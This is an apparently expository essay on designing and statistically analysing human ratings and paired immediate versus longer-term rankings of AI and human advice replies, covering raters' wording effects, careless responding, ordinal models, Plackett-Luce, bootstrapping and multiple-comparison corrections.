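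## The case for pairing ratings with two rankings, and how the task is built

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues use rankings to find out which reply raters prefer and ratings to work out why. But with a single ranking, raters have to decide for themselves whether "best" means most beneficial immediately or in the longer term.

Suppose 100 raters all agree that the man with the loan would rather read the comforting reply tonight but that the plan would do him more good by the spring. A researcher asks them only which reply is best. If 60 of them think about tonight and 40 about the spring, the comforting reply wins 60 to 40. If a small change to the instructions reverses that split, the plan wins 60 to 40. The result depends on how the raters read the question, which their answers don't show, even though they agree about both replies. If the researcher asks about each period separately, all 100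 choose the comforting reply for tonight and the plan for the spring.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues keep the question about immediate benefit, even though the point of advice is later benefit, because advice helps only if people take it. If the man hates the tone of a reply, he may never call the lender. A model trained on longer-term rankings alone could give sound advice that nobody wants to hear, and the immediate ranking would give developers some warning of that.

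In a survey by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 148 undergraduates ranked three chatbots for advice on personal well-being: an ordinary commercial one, a coach and a friend. Only a minority chose the coach, whatever their level of trust in AI, although the researchers' other studies suggest that language models are good at coach-like guidance. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that people will ask for the kind of help a model gives best, though the survey doesn't show that a coach would have helped these students more.

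### Does looking ahead make raters more thoughtful?

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked about the future partly because they wanted "richer, more reflective preferences". They expected that raters who looked ahead would examine their own judgments and think about consequences. They cite two pieces of psychological research in support, one on abstract thinking and one on New Year's resolutions.

The work on abstract thinking belongs to construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, a study of students' environmental behaviour, gives the example of a conference. A year ahead, a person might think of it as a chance to learn about new research, while the day before she might think about ironing her trousers. If the theory is right, a rater who considers the man's situation in the spring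 will think about his debt, and one who considers tonight will think about the drawer full of letters.

This supports the longer-term question only if mentioning a distant period makes raters think more abstractly, and if thinking abstractly makes them better judges of advice.

The cited paper, *Using Abstractness to Confront Challenges* (Carrera, Muñoz and colleagues, 2019), bears only indirectly on whether abstract thinking improves judgment. Carrera and colleagues built on earlier findings that people in an abstract frame of mind give more weight to how desirable an action is. Across five studies, they found that such people were more willing to attempt desirable but demanding things. They measured willingness to act, which is different from judging advice for someone else. An abstract frame of mind could even make a rater too optimistic. If she is thinking mainly about how good it would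 be for the man to be out of debt, she may underestimate how hard he'll find it to pick up the phone.

Research on patience is somewhat more relevant. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers ways to make people less inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later. In all seven experiments it describes on abstract thinking, encouraging people to think abstractly made them more patient. But the researchers encouraged this directly, for example by exposing people to abstract words, rather than relying on a mention of a distant date. The review also describes a group that tested the opposite idea, that concrete thinking makes people more patient.

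The evidence that distance in time makes people think abstractly is now weak. In *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, Keil (2020) noted signs of publication bias in the literature and a median sample of only 48 people. The project, CLIMR, repeated a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope, the psychologists behind construal level theory, along with tests of other kinds of distance. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) reports the results from 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time made people's thinking more abstract by only 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. The paper concludes that there is "limited evidence" for the theory's predictions.

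Defenders of the theory object that many of the participants were inattentive, and they point to recent large, preregistered studies that did find the effect. Even if they are right, the theory complicates this design. According to *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, the theory also treats other people as more distant than oneself. A rater reading a stranger's post is therefore already at a distance when she ranks the replies for tonight, so ranking them for the spring may change her thinking less than it would change the poster's.

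The longer-term question is still useful. A researcher who wants to know which reply raters expect to help more in the longer term has to ask them, whether or not the question makes them more reflective. But she shouldn't present the longer-term ranking as the more thoughtful of the two without evidence of her own.

Research on resolutions also complicates the split between immediate and longer-term benefit. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, asked 2,000 American adults about a New Year's resolution and sent follow-up surveys about every four months. At the start, participants rated their resolutions as more important and useful (6.27 out of 7) than enjoyable and engaging (5.41). Yet enjoyment predicted how well they had kept the resolution by the next survey (standardised coefficient 0.22), while importance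 did not (−0.05, not statistically significant). Enjoyment still predicted success later in the year, but less strongly (0.10 and 0.08). Only 577 people completed all four surveys. In a separate experiment, increasing people's enjoyment of a health app led them to use it more over 24 hours.

So a rater predicting later benefit should consider how the man will feel while he follows the advice. This doesn't automatically favor the comforting reply, since Woolley and colleagues asked about enjoyment of the activity, and a reply can be pleasant to read without making the phone call easier. But a reply that breaks the work into bearable steps could be better both now and later.

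### The CHI task from start to finish

For the first study in their paper, published at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues recruited 161 people through Prolific. The participants were teachers, recruitment or career coaches, therapists, nutritionists, personal trainers, human resources staff and people in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be. The researchers told participants that their judgments would inform the design of advice-giving tools, and paid them $8 an hour.

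Each participant worked through two posts, which the software picked at random from a pool of 50. After reading each post, she saw four anonymous replies one at a time, in random order. She rated the six statements for each reply and could click a button to reread the post.

Before moving on, the rater answered a written question about the one thing she would ask the adviser to add or change. In their second study, the researchers had a language model edit some of the replies to follow these suggestions. They could do this for only 25 of the 50 posts, because the others didn't have enough usable suggestions for both the human comment and the GPT-4o reply. The written answers can also show details that the ratings can't, such as which sentence made a reply confusing.

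Once she had rated all four replies, she saw them together and dragged them into order from best to worst overall. She then ordered them by longer-term impact, and repeated the sequence for the other post. At the end, she looked through all eight replies again and marked any that she thought an AI had written. Asking about AI last was sensible, because asking before the rankings would have encouraged her to judge the replies by their suspected source.

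For the overall ranking, the researchers asked "which response is the most effective overall". This question isn't specifically about immediate benefit, and raters may well take the longer view anyway when judging advice on self-discipline, the subject of these posts. Yet the paper presents the study as a way to reveal trade-offs between "immediate appeal vs. long-term benefit". Comparing the two CHI rankings can show how raters' choices change when they consider a period of months instead of an unspecified period, but not what they think the man would want tonight.

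### The July 2026 questions

Kumar, Vold and colleagues replaced the overall question with one about immediate preference. Each rater judged the replies to four posts from a pool of 165. Raters ranked the replies by what the person asking for advice would most want to receive right now, and separately by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. They could click on each box to reread the full reply before dragging it into place.

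| Ranking | What the rater judges | Period | What she should consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI, overall best | Which reply is most effective | None given | Effectiveness |
| CHI, longer-term impact | Which reply would benefit the person most | "the next few months" | Feasibility, motivation and adherence, lasting benefit |
| July, immediate preference | Which reply the person would most want | "right now" | Comfort, validation, acceptability, emotional relief |
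| July, longer-term help | Which reply would help the person make progress | "in the longer run" | Understanding, informed decisions, responsibility, protection, realistic next steps |

The July questions at least make raters consider the immediate period, which the CHI questions don't. But each of the newer questions also describes what a good reply looks like, which affects what the rankings can show.

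### Problems with the wording

The CHI longer-term question gives raters conflicting instructions. They must imagine that the person follows the advice "consistently over the next few months", but also consider feasibility and adherence. The person's chances of following the advice don't matter if raters have to assume that the person follows it.

The conflict can change which reply wins. Suppose a rater compares the plan with a gentler reply that suggests opening one letter a day. She thinks the plan would be worth 10 points to him if he followed it, and the gentler reply 6. She also thinks he has a 40% chance of following the plan and an 80% chance of following the gentler advice. If she takes for granted that he follows it, she ranks the plan first, by 10 to 6. If she allows for the chance that he won't, and counts abandoned advice as worth nothing, the comparison is

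plan: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

gentler reply: 0.8 × 6 = 4.8

Now the gentler reply comes first. Some raters will probably consider how likely the person is to follow the advice, while others will assume he does, and the rankings won't show which. Asking about two periods was meant to remove this kind of hidden choice. A researcher could avoid it by asking separately how likely the person is to follow the advice and how much it would help if he did.

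The July questions have a different problem because the criteria change along with the period. Raters consider comfort and relief when ranking immediate preference, but responsibility and realistic next steps when ranking longer-term help. If the comforting reply falls from first to third, raters may be thinking about a later date, or they may simply no longer be judging comfort. They might have ranked the replies in much the same way if the researchers had asked which one was most realistic and responsible, without mentioning time.

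To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the criterion the same and change only the period. She might ask which reply would help the man make the most progress by tomorrow evening, and then by the summer. She could also ask which reply would bring him the most relief at each date, since a repayment deal may well bring more relief by the summer. Neither paper includes comparisons like these.

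The July wording is defensible because Kumar, Vold and colleagues are mainly interested in the conflict between comfort and progress, and their questions describe it clearly. A question that mentioned only the date would leave each rater to decide what counts as benefit. However, the July wording makes their results at least as much about comfort and progress as about time.

Raters could also guess from the phrase "even if less comforting" which answer the researchers expect. A rater who has just put the comforting reply first for tonight might take the phrase as a suggestion to move that reply down. Psychologists call such cues "demand characteristics", and Kumar, Zhang and colleagues list them among the risks of having each person judge every reply.

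The longer-term question also overlaps with the July rating statements, since both cover understanding, responsibility and protection from harm. If ratings match the longer-term ranking better than the immediate one, similar wording may be part of the reason.

### Guessing what somebody else wants

Kumar, Vold and colleagues point out that neither July ranking records which reply the rater herself prefers. One advantage is that a rater who likes blunt advice can set her own taste aside. But the immediate ranking can be wrong in a way that a personal preference can't, because she may predict that the man wants sympathy when he would find it patronising.

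The instructions make this mistake more likely for some posts. They direct the rater to "what would feel comforting, validating, acceptable, or emotionally relieving in the moment". That suits a post from a man who can't sleep because of his debts, but the pool also includes career questions and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A person who asks how to word a job application may most want a direct answer right away. The rater then has to either predict what this person wants or reward the most soothing reply.

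The July raters, who earned £6 an hour, lived in the United States, spoke English and described themselves as experienced in giving advice. That experience may help them predict what works, but it doesn't necessarily help them know what somebody in trouble wants to hear. A researcher could check the immediate ranking by asking some of the people who wrote the posts to rank the replies.

### Which question comes first

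In the CHI study, the overall question comes before the longer-term one, which begins "Now, think about each response in terms of its longer-term impact". Kumar, Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the replies, but they don't report randomising the order of the two ranking questions. Kumar, Vold and colleagues also describe shuffling the replies but don't mention shuffling the questions.

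Asking for the two rankings in a fixed order can bias the results in either direction. A rater who has just sorted the replies may leave them mostly in place because she is tired or wants to appear consistent, which would make the two rankings more alike than her opinions are. Another rater may assume that a second question calls for a different answer and change her ranking for that reason, which would make the two rankings less alike.

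The usual solution is to have half the raters rank for immediate benefit first and the other half rank for longer-term benefit first. The researcher can then compare each group's first rankings, which no earlier ranking could have influenced. This loses the advantage of comparing each rater's own two rankings, so it works best as a check alongside the main analysis. For future work, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues recommend more posts per rater and counterbalanced blocks, in which different raters go through the material in different orders.

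Rating before ranking makes raters read every reply before they compare them, which is useful when a reply runs to 200 words. But it also draws their attention to the researchers' criteria. After rating four replies on whether they seem keener to please than to guide, a CHI rater may penalise flattery in her rankings more than she otherwise would have. A researcher could test for this by having a small group rank the replies without rating them.

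### How much work each person does

The number of ratings is the number of posts multiplied by the number of replies per post and the number of statements per reply. Each post also needs two rankings.

| Study | Posts | Replies per post | Statements | Ratings per person | Rankings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI, both studies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 4 |
| July, Study 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 | 8 |
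| July, Study 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 | 8 |

CHI participants in the first study took a median of about 21 minutes, which included writing eight suggestions. In the second July study, the median was 22.1 minutes for twice as many replies. The July raters may have worked faster per reply without rushing, because they had no suggestions to write and the researchers had told the unadapted model to keep its replies to a short paragraph.

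Ratings make up most of the work in every study. By the time a rater starts the longer-term ranking, she has already read every reply and sorted the set once, so the second ranking should add little work. Adding replies adds more. Going from four replies to six means ten more ratings per post and more than twice as many pairs for the rater to compare in each ranking. But it also lets the researchers compare more sources using the same person's judgments. With six replies, Study 1 could include the baseline model, two ways of prompting it, and three imitation models.

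More posts per person help separate a rater's habits from her reaction to a particular problem. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues list having only two posts per rater as a limitation of their study.

### Untouched lists and careless answers

In the second July study, the ranking list started in the order in which the replies had appeared, so a participant could submit a complete ranking without moving anything. Of the 159 participants who finished, 17 left the list unchanged in all eight rankings.

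They almost certainly weren't expressing a preference. Four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a rater with real opinions would agree with a randomly chosen starting order about once in 24 rankings. The chance of agreeing eight times in a row is about 1 in 110 billion. The ratings had no pattern as obvious as this, since nobody gave the same score to all 80 statements.

If the starting order is random, untouched lists don't favour any one model, but they pull the results towards an even split. Suppose the other 142 people put one model above another in 60% of their rankings, and the 17 are split evenly by chance. The figure for the whole group is then 58.9%. Untouched lists also hide differences between the two periods, because both rankings begin in the same order. A gap of 10 percentage points among the 142 would shrink to 8.9 in the full sample. The 17 never moved anything, but others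 may have moved only their favourite to the top, which is harder to detect.

The rule that two of the studies used against careless raters would not have caught this. In the CHI study and the first July study, the researchers decided in advance to exclude anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. The rule covers only the rating screens, so someone could rate carefully and then skip through the rankings. It is also lenient, since a rater would have to read at 764 words a minute to finish an average-length GPT-4o reply in 15 seconds.

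Kumar, Zhang and colleagues also worried that participants might get a chatbot to do the task for them, so they disabled copying and pasting and told participants not to use outside tools. They then ran an AI-writing detector on ten random batches of 40 written suggestions. It classified nine batches as human and gave the tenth an AI score of 80.5%. The researchers warn that such detectors are unreliable, and this one checked only the written answers.

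For Study 1 of the July studies, Kumar, Vold and colleagues planned to recruit 300 people but ended up with 199 complete sessions. The speed rule removed 21 of them, leaving 178. They had also planned to exclude people who failed an attention check, but the answers to that check were unavailable. They report their main results with and without the 21 fast participants.

For Study 2, they kept all 159 people in the main analysis because they could not claim to have set an exclusion rule in advance. They then checked for warning signs. Besides the 17 untouched lists, 18 people finished in under ten minutes and 27 failed to recall four situations. Some people showed more than one sign, and 54 showed at least one. The strictest additional analysis excludes those 54 and uses the remaining 105, about two-thirds of the sample. Some of the 54 may have been careful, since a person can judge a post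 attentively and later forget it.

A better interface would prevent some of this. The list could start empty, so that the rater has to place each reply, or start in a new random order for each question, so that two untouched lists would usually differ. The software could also record whether the rater opened the replies and moved any of them, which would let the researcher set an exclusion rule for the ranking screens before collecting data. Someone in a hurry could still drag boxes around without reading.

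## How the ratings and the two rankings are analysed

A reply's average rating depends partly on how generous its raters were and how hard the post was to answer. A mixed-effects model separates these influences from the quality of the source. For one criterion, it splits the rating that rater *i* gives to source *s* in situation *j* into

rating = μ + βₛ + uᵢ + vⱼ + e

Here μ is the average rating for a reference source, such as an unadapted model, and βₛ is how many points source *s* scores above or below that average. The term uᵢ is how generously the rater scores in general, vⱼ is how high or low replies to that post tend to score, and e is whatever remains. Statisticians call β a fixed effect because the researcher wants to know about those particular sources. They call u and v random effects because the researcher treats the raters and posts as samples from larger populations.

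The generous and strict raters in the earlier example gave scores three points apart, but both rated the plan one point above the comforting reply. The model treats the three-point gap as a difference between the raters and the one-point gap as a difference between the responses.

In their first July study, Kumar, Vold and colleagues fitted a separate model of this kind for each of the five criteria. They added terms for the collection the post came from, the rater's experience with language models and with giving advice, and the post's position in the session. In the CHI study, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues included a random effect for the post but none for the rater. Leaving out the rater effect probably does little harm to the comparison of sources, because every rater judged all four. It matters more for their borderline finding that raters' previous use of language models was related to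 their clarity ratings (0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.06). Each rater gave eight clarity ratings, and without a rater term the model treats them almost as if they came from eight people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

This simple kind of random effect moves all of a rater's scores up or down together. It doesn't account for a rater who dislikes one particular source, or for a source that does well on debt and badly on grief. The analyst can add terms for both, called random slopes, if there are enough data to estimate them.

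### When equal steps mislead

The mixed-effects model above treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. A cumulative link model doesn't. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, explain it as a model of an opinion that varies continuously but that the rater has to report in one of a few categories. Thresholds, written τ, divide the range of opinion into those categories. The probability that a rater answers *k* is

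P(Y = *k*) = F(τₖ − η) − F(τₖ₋₁ − η)

F is a cumulative distribution function, often the normal one, and η contains the effects of source, rater and situation. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, and the model estimates their positions from the ratings. If raters rarely move from "agree" to "strongly agree", the last threshold will be far from the one before it. Adding random effects for raters and situations makes this a cumulative link mixed model.

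If two neighbouring thresholds are at −1 and 1 and η is 0, the normal curve gives a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 for the category between them and 0.16 for any higher category. For a reply one unit better, η is 1 and the probability of a higher category rises to 0.50. A source's effect is therefore a shift in opinion, which the model converts into different numbers of rating points at different places on the scale.

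Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as equally spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones and reverse the order of two averages.

A reversal can happen when many ratings are near the top of the scale. Suppose raters round their opinions to the nearest whole number, with 7 as the maximum. Their opinions of a safe reply average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their opinions of a divisive reply average 7 with a standard deviation of 2. The safe reply then gets an average rating of about 6.5 and the divisive one about 6.2, although opinion of the divisive reply is higher on average. This happens because the limit of 7 lowers the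 ratings of raters who love the divisive reply but doesn't raise the ratings of those who dislike it. A basic cumulative model can also go wrong here because it assumes the same spread of opinion for every source, so the analyst has to let the spread differ.

According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging the ratings of several statements doesn't solve the problem. Some tests that researchers regard as safe for ordinal data don't solve it either. Syiem and Velloso point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test relies on the distances between scores, because it subtracts one paired score from the other before ranking the differences. In their sample of 94 CHI papers from 2024, it was the most common named test for comparing two conditions, with 61 uses, while cumulative link models were used only ten times.

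Other researchers defend treating ordinal scores as equally spaced, mainly for scores that combine several related statements. Syiem and Velloso report much wider agreement that analysts shouldn't do so for single statements, the kind the advice studies use. But the choice of model won't always change the conclusion. *Are Caption Metrics Broken* (2026) applied both kinds of model to captions that people rated from 1 to 7. The researchers expected similar results for ratings of caption quality, which had little skew and few scores at either end. Ratings of how well people understood the captions were more compressed, with up to 37% of answers at the top of the scale in some conditions.

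Both Kumar papers treat the ratings as equally spaced. Unequal spacing is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly two points, like the one for tone fit in the first July study. It could more easily affect a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points, so an analyst should also fit the ordinal model when differences are that small.

### Counting wins

Rankings need a different summary. In a choice set of K responses, the response at rank *r* beats K − *r* of its K − 1 competitors, a share of

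(K − *r*) / (K − 1)

A response's score is the share of the other responses it ranks above. With four responses, first place scores 1, second 0.67, third 0.33 and last 0. The analyst averages a source's scores over each rater's posts and then over raters, so that each rater counts equally even if some judged more posts. The result is the source's probability of superiority.

The measure always averages 50% across all the sources in a choice set. A source at 50% beats half of its competitors on average, but is not necessarily equal to the baseline model. Each step up the ranking adds the same amount, so moving from fourth to third counts as much as moving from second to first.

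The head-to-head rate is the share of rankings that place one source above another. A source's probability of superiority is the average of its head-to-head rates against its competitors, so it depends on which sources it is compared with. In the first July study, the imitation models had probabilities of superiority of 32% to 38% but ranked above the baseline only 23% to 26% of the time. The first figures are higher partly because each imitation also competed with the two others. A developer deciding whether to replace the baseline needs the head-to-head rate against it.

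### A worked example

In this invented example, three raters judge four replies to the man with the loan: the comforting reply (A), the plan (B), the long reply (C) and the scolding reply (D). They also rate how much each reply would help.

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Ranking for now | Ranking for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | A B C D | B A C D |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | B A C D | B C A D |
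| 3 | 7 | 5 | A C B D | A B C D |

A and B both have an average rating of 6, so the ratings show no difference between them. The rankings do:

A now: (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.89

A later: (0.67 + 0.33 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

B now: (0.67 + 1 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.67

B later: (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.89

A and B exchange places. C stays at 0.44 and D at 0.

B ranks above A in one of the three rankings for immediate benefit and in two of the three for longer-term benefit. The difference comes from rater 1, the only rater who reverses the order of A and B. She gave both replies a 6, so her ratings don't show that her preference depends on the time frame.

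The probabilities of superiority also change when raters move C relative to A or B. Rater 2 prefers B to A in both rankings, but in the longer-term ranking she also puts C above A, which lowers A's score. Rater 3 prefers A to B in both, but he moves B above C in the longer-term ranking, which raises B's score. Reporting both measures helps because an analyst who looked only at the overall scores might overestimate how many people had changed their minds about A and B.

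### A model for whole rankings

Win rates describe the rankings without saying how raters might have produced them. The Plackett-Luce model describes such a process. Every reply has a positive weight, *w*, and the rater builds her ranking from the top. She chooses the first reply with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, then chooses the next from those that remain in the same way. For four replies,

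P(ABCD) = *w*ᴬ / (*w*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ + *w*ᶜ + *w*ᴰ) × *w*ᴮ / (*w*ᴮ + *w*ᶜ + *w*ᴰ) × *w*ᶜ / (*w*ᶜ + *w*ᴰ)

where the raised letters only label the replies. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 0.13. The model also predicts that A will beat B in 4/7 of rankings, or 57%. To fit the model, the analyst looks for the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the model has no zero point either.

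Its main assumption is Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. Near-duplicate replies can violate this assumption. Suppose half of all raters want comfort and half want a plan, and they rank one reply of each kind. If we add a second comforting reply that is almost identical to the first, the plan should still come first in half of the rankings and beat each comforting reply in half of them. No set of weights can produce both results. With equal weights, the plan beats each comforting reply half the time but comes first only a third of the time. Doubling the plan's weight puts it first half the time, but it then beats each comforting reply two-thirds of the time.

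This could matter in the first July study, where the researchers trained three of the six sources on the same collection of human replies. The basic model also assumes that all raters share the same weights and that they rank the replies from best to worst. The second assumption doesn't hold for a rater who starts by putting the worst reply last.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues used a simpler approach for their planned tests in that study. They treated each imitation model's result against the baseline as a win or a loss, then modelled the odds of winning with random effects for rater and situation, separately for each time horizon. This tests the imitation models against the baseline but ignores the order of the other replies.

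### How much evidence the rankings contain

A ranking of four replies gives six pairwise preferences, but they aren't independent, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, while four replies can be ranked in only 24.

In the first July study, 178 raters produced 712 rankings of six replies for each horizon, and each set of 712 contains 10,680 pairs. Treating these pairs as separate votes would make the margin of error far too narrow. Even the 712 rankings are not independent, because each person made four of them, and a rater who likes blunt advice in one probably likes it in the others.

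The participant bootstrap deals with this by keeping each person's answers together. A computer draws 178 raters at random from the original 178, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the result for that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Kumar, Vold and colleagues used 20,000 samples for the probabilities of superiority.

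In the worked example with three raters, the interval for the change in B's head-to-head rate against A between now and later runs from 0 to 100 percentage points. It is this wide because Rater 1 is missing from 8 of the 27 equally likely samples, and in those samples the rate doesn't change. In one of the 27, she is drawn all three times, and the rate rises by 100 points.

Resampling raters keeps the same set of posts. If 1,000 people all judged replies to the same two posts, the interval would be narrow, but a different pair of posts might produce a different winner. In these studies, each person judges several situations and several people judge each situation (a crossed design). The results could vary with the choice of raters or situations, so an interval that allows only for the choice of raters will usually be too narrow for conclusions about advice in general.

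An analyst can resample the posts as well as the raters, or use a model with random effects for both. For average ratings, that model also needs to let the difference between sources vary from post to post, because a single term for each post captures only how well its replies score overall.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap intervals apply only to the situations they observed. The second July study covered 163 situations, with about four raters each, so its results depend much less on any one post than those in my two-post example. The ranking tests in the CHI study have a similar limit. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues describe calculating win rates for each post, but their tests have 160 degrees of freedom, which matches one value for each of the 161 raters.

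### Testing the change between now and later

Suppose a model beats the baseline in 57% of longer-term rankings, with an interval from 53% to 61%, and in 52% of immediate rankings, with an interval from 48% to 56%. Only the longer-term result is statistically significant, because only its interval excludes 50%. This doesn't establish that the horizon made a difference. Testing that requires an interval for the gap of 5 percentage points between the two results.

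Because each rater made both rankings, the analyst can calculate her change directly:

*d* = her rate for later − her rate for now

A paired test checks whether the average of *d* differs from zero. Its precision depends on how strongly the two sets of answers are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the interval for the 5-point gap would run from about −0.7 to 10.7, and the horizon might have made no difference. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from 1 to 9. The two separate intervals would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether the gap differs from zero.

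In the worked example, the changes in whether B beats A are 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard error are both 0.33, which gives *t* = 1 and a p-value of 0.42. Three raters provide no good evidence of a change, even though the win rates look very different.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 separately for each ranking question and didn't report a test of the change between the two questions. Kumar, Vold and colleagues did report the paired gap in their second July study, using a bootstrap that kept each rater's two rankings together.

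Comparing ratings with rankings requires the same care. If a source differs significantly from the baseline on ratings but not on rankings, or the reverse, that alone doesn't show that the two measures disagree. Their units also differ, as ratings are in scale points and rankings are in wins.

### Testing many criteria

If there were no real differences at all, a test at the usual 5% level would still find one about once in 20 attempts. The CHI study planned three comparisons between sources for each of six statements, which makes 18 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

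1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

The real chance is probably lower because the ratings are related to one another, but it is still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance limit by the number of tests, so with three tests each p-value has to be below 0.0167. Holm's method uses that limit for the smallest p-value, 0.025 for the next and 0.05 for the largest, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its limit. If the p-values are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm. Both methods keep the chance of getting any false positives across the set to 5% or less.

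The researcher also has to decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. Kumar, Vold and colleagues registered a Holm correction across the three imitation models within each criterion, but not across the five criteria. That is reasonable if each criterion is used to answer a separate question, but anyone who searches all five for a significant result should expect more false positives than the correction allows for.

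The researchers did not register a correction for the second July study, but they later applied Bonferroni to six ranking comparisons and fifteen rating comparisons. One model's advantage over the baseline for longer-term help remained statistically significant, but its gain in truth and accountability did not. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues followed their plan to treat the comparisons as exploratory and report uncorrected p-values. Their results are therefore more useful for choosing which differences to test next than for confirming any particular one.

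### Modelling ratings and rankings together

So far, the ratings and rankings have been analysed separately. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, present the Mallows-Binomial model, which combines scores and rankings without converting one into the other. They applied it to grant reviews in which judges scored the proposals, discussed them and then privately ranked their favourites.

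The model gives each response *j* a true quality *p*ⱼ between 0 and 1, where lower is better. That quality determines the average score, and the order of the qualities determines the most likely ranking. The probability of a judge's ranking and scores is

P(ranking, scores) = [e^(−θ*d*) / ψ(θ)] × ∏ⱼ Binomial(*x*ⱼ; *M*, *p*ⱼ)

The first part is the Mallows model for rankings. Here, *d* is the number of pairs that the judge orders differently from the true order, and θ measures how strongly judges agree. The term ψ(θ) makes the probabilities of all rankings add up to 1. If the true order is ABCD and θ is 1, a judge has a 31% chance of producing that order and a 12% chance of producing BACD, which reverses one pair.

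The second part covers the scores, where each *x*ⱼ is a whole number from 0 to *M* with expected value *M* × *p*ⱼ. To use the model for a seven-point scale where 7 is best, the analyst would subtract each rating from 7, so that the scores run from 0 to 6. In the worked example, A and B both have an average converted score of 1, so the rankings alone determine their order. If a third reply had much worse ratings, the model could also estimate how far behind it was.

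Pearce and Erosheva's model assumes that scores and rankings reflect the same underlying quality, and that they are independent once that quality is known. It doesn't require a judge's scores to match her ranking, or the same people to provide both. The independence assumption is doubtful for the advice studies, because a rater who has just given A a 7 and B a 5 will probably rank A above B to be consistent, even if both ratings were careless. The model would then count her mistake as two separate pieces of evidence. This may be less of a problem for the grant reviewers, who had a discussion between the two tasks.

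A shared quality is an even bigger problem with two horizons. Combining all six rankings in the worked example puts A above B three times and B above A three times. A model with one true order would treat this as disagreement about which reply is better, although part of it comes from rater 1 answering two different questions. The analyst should fit the horizons separately or give each reply two qualities, one for immediate benefit and one for later benefit. She also has to decide which ratings belong with which ranking. A rating for tone might reflect immediate appeal and one for accountability might reflect later benefit, but combining all five criteria into one score would again require choosing weights.

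Like the linear model, the binomial part assumes that the scores are equally spaced. It also ties their spread to their average, so on a seven-point scale, an average of 4 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2. If a divisive reply gets only 1s and 7s in equal numbers, its scores also average 4 but have a standard deviation of 3, and the model would describe them badly.

*Modeling Preferences* (2023), which builds on this work, lists further limits. The original model doesn't allow for groups of judges with different preferences, and it can't handle judges who see different sets of objects. Raters in the advice studies all see the same sources but read different posts. An analyst could treat each source as the object, but only by assuming that its quality is the same for every post.

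## Why ratings and rankings of the same responses disagree

Pearce and Erosheva's model treats a judge's scores and her ranking as two measurements of the same quality. If that is right, ratings and rankings disagree only because both contain error and because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record small preferences. The other explanation is that people attend to different things in the two tasks. A rater who scores the comforting reply on its own might think mostly about its tone, and notice that it gives the man nothing to do only when she compares it with the plan.

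These explanations predict different patterns. If error is the cause, most disagreements should involve replies of nearly equal quality, and disagreements should become rarer as researchers combine judgments from more raters. Random error can shrink an 80% majority for the plan to 60%, but it can't produce a 60% majority for the comforting reply. If people attend to different things, such a reversal is possible, and adding raters would make it clearer.

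A few extreme scores can change which response has the higher average rating, so an analyst should use each person's ratings to order the responses before comparing that order with the rankings.

### How often the formats contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Of the 26 people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, half scored single responses from 1 to 7, and the other half saw two responses together and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into rankings, counting equal scores as ties. The results below cover 500 pairs and combine three people's answers per item.

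| Result from ratings | Direct choice: equal | Direct choice: response 1 | Direct choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings gave different results for 59.4% of response pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo both rated and ranked about 42,000 pairs, the results differed for 58%.

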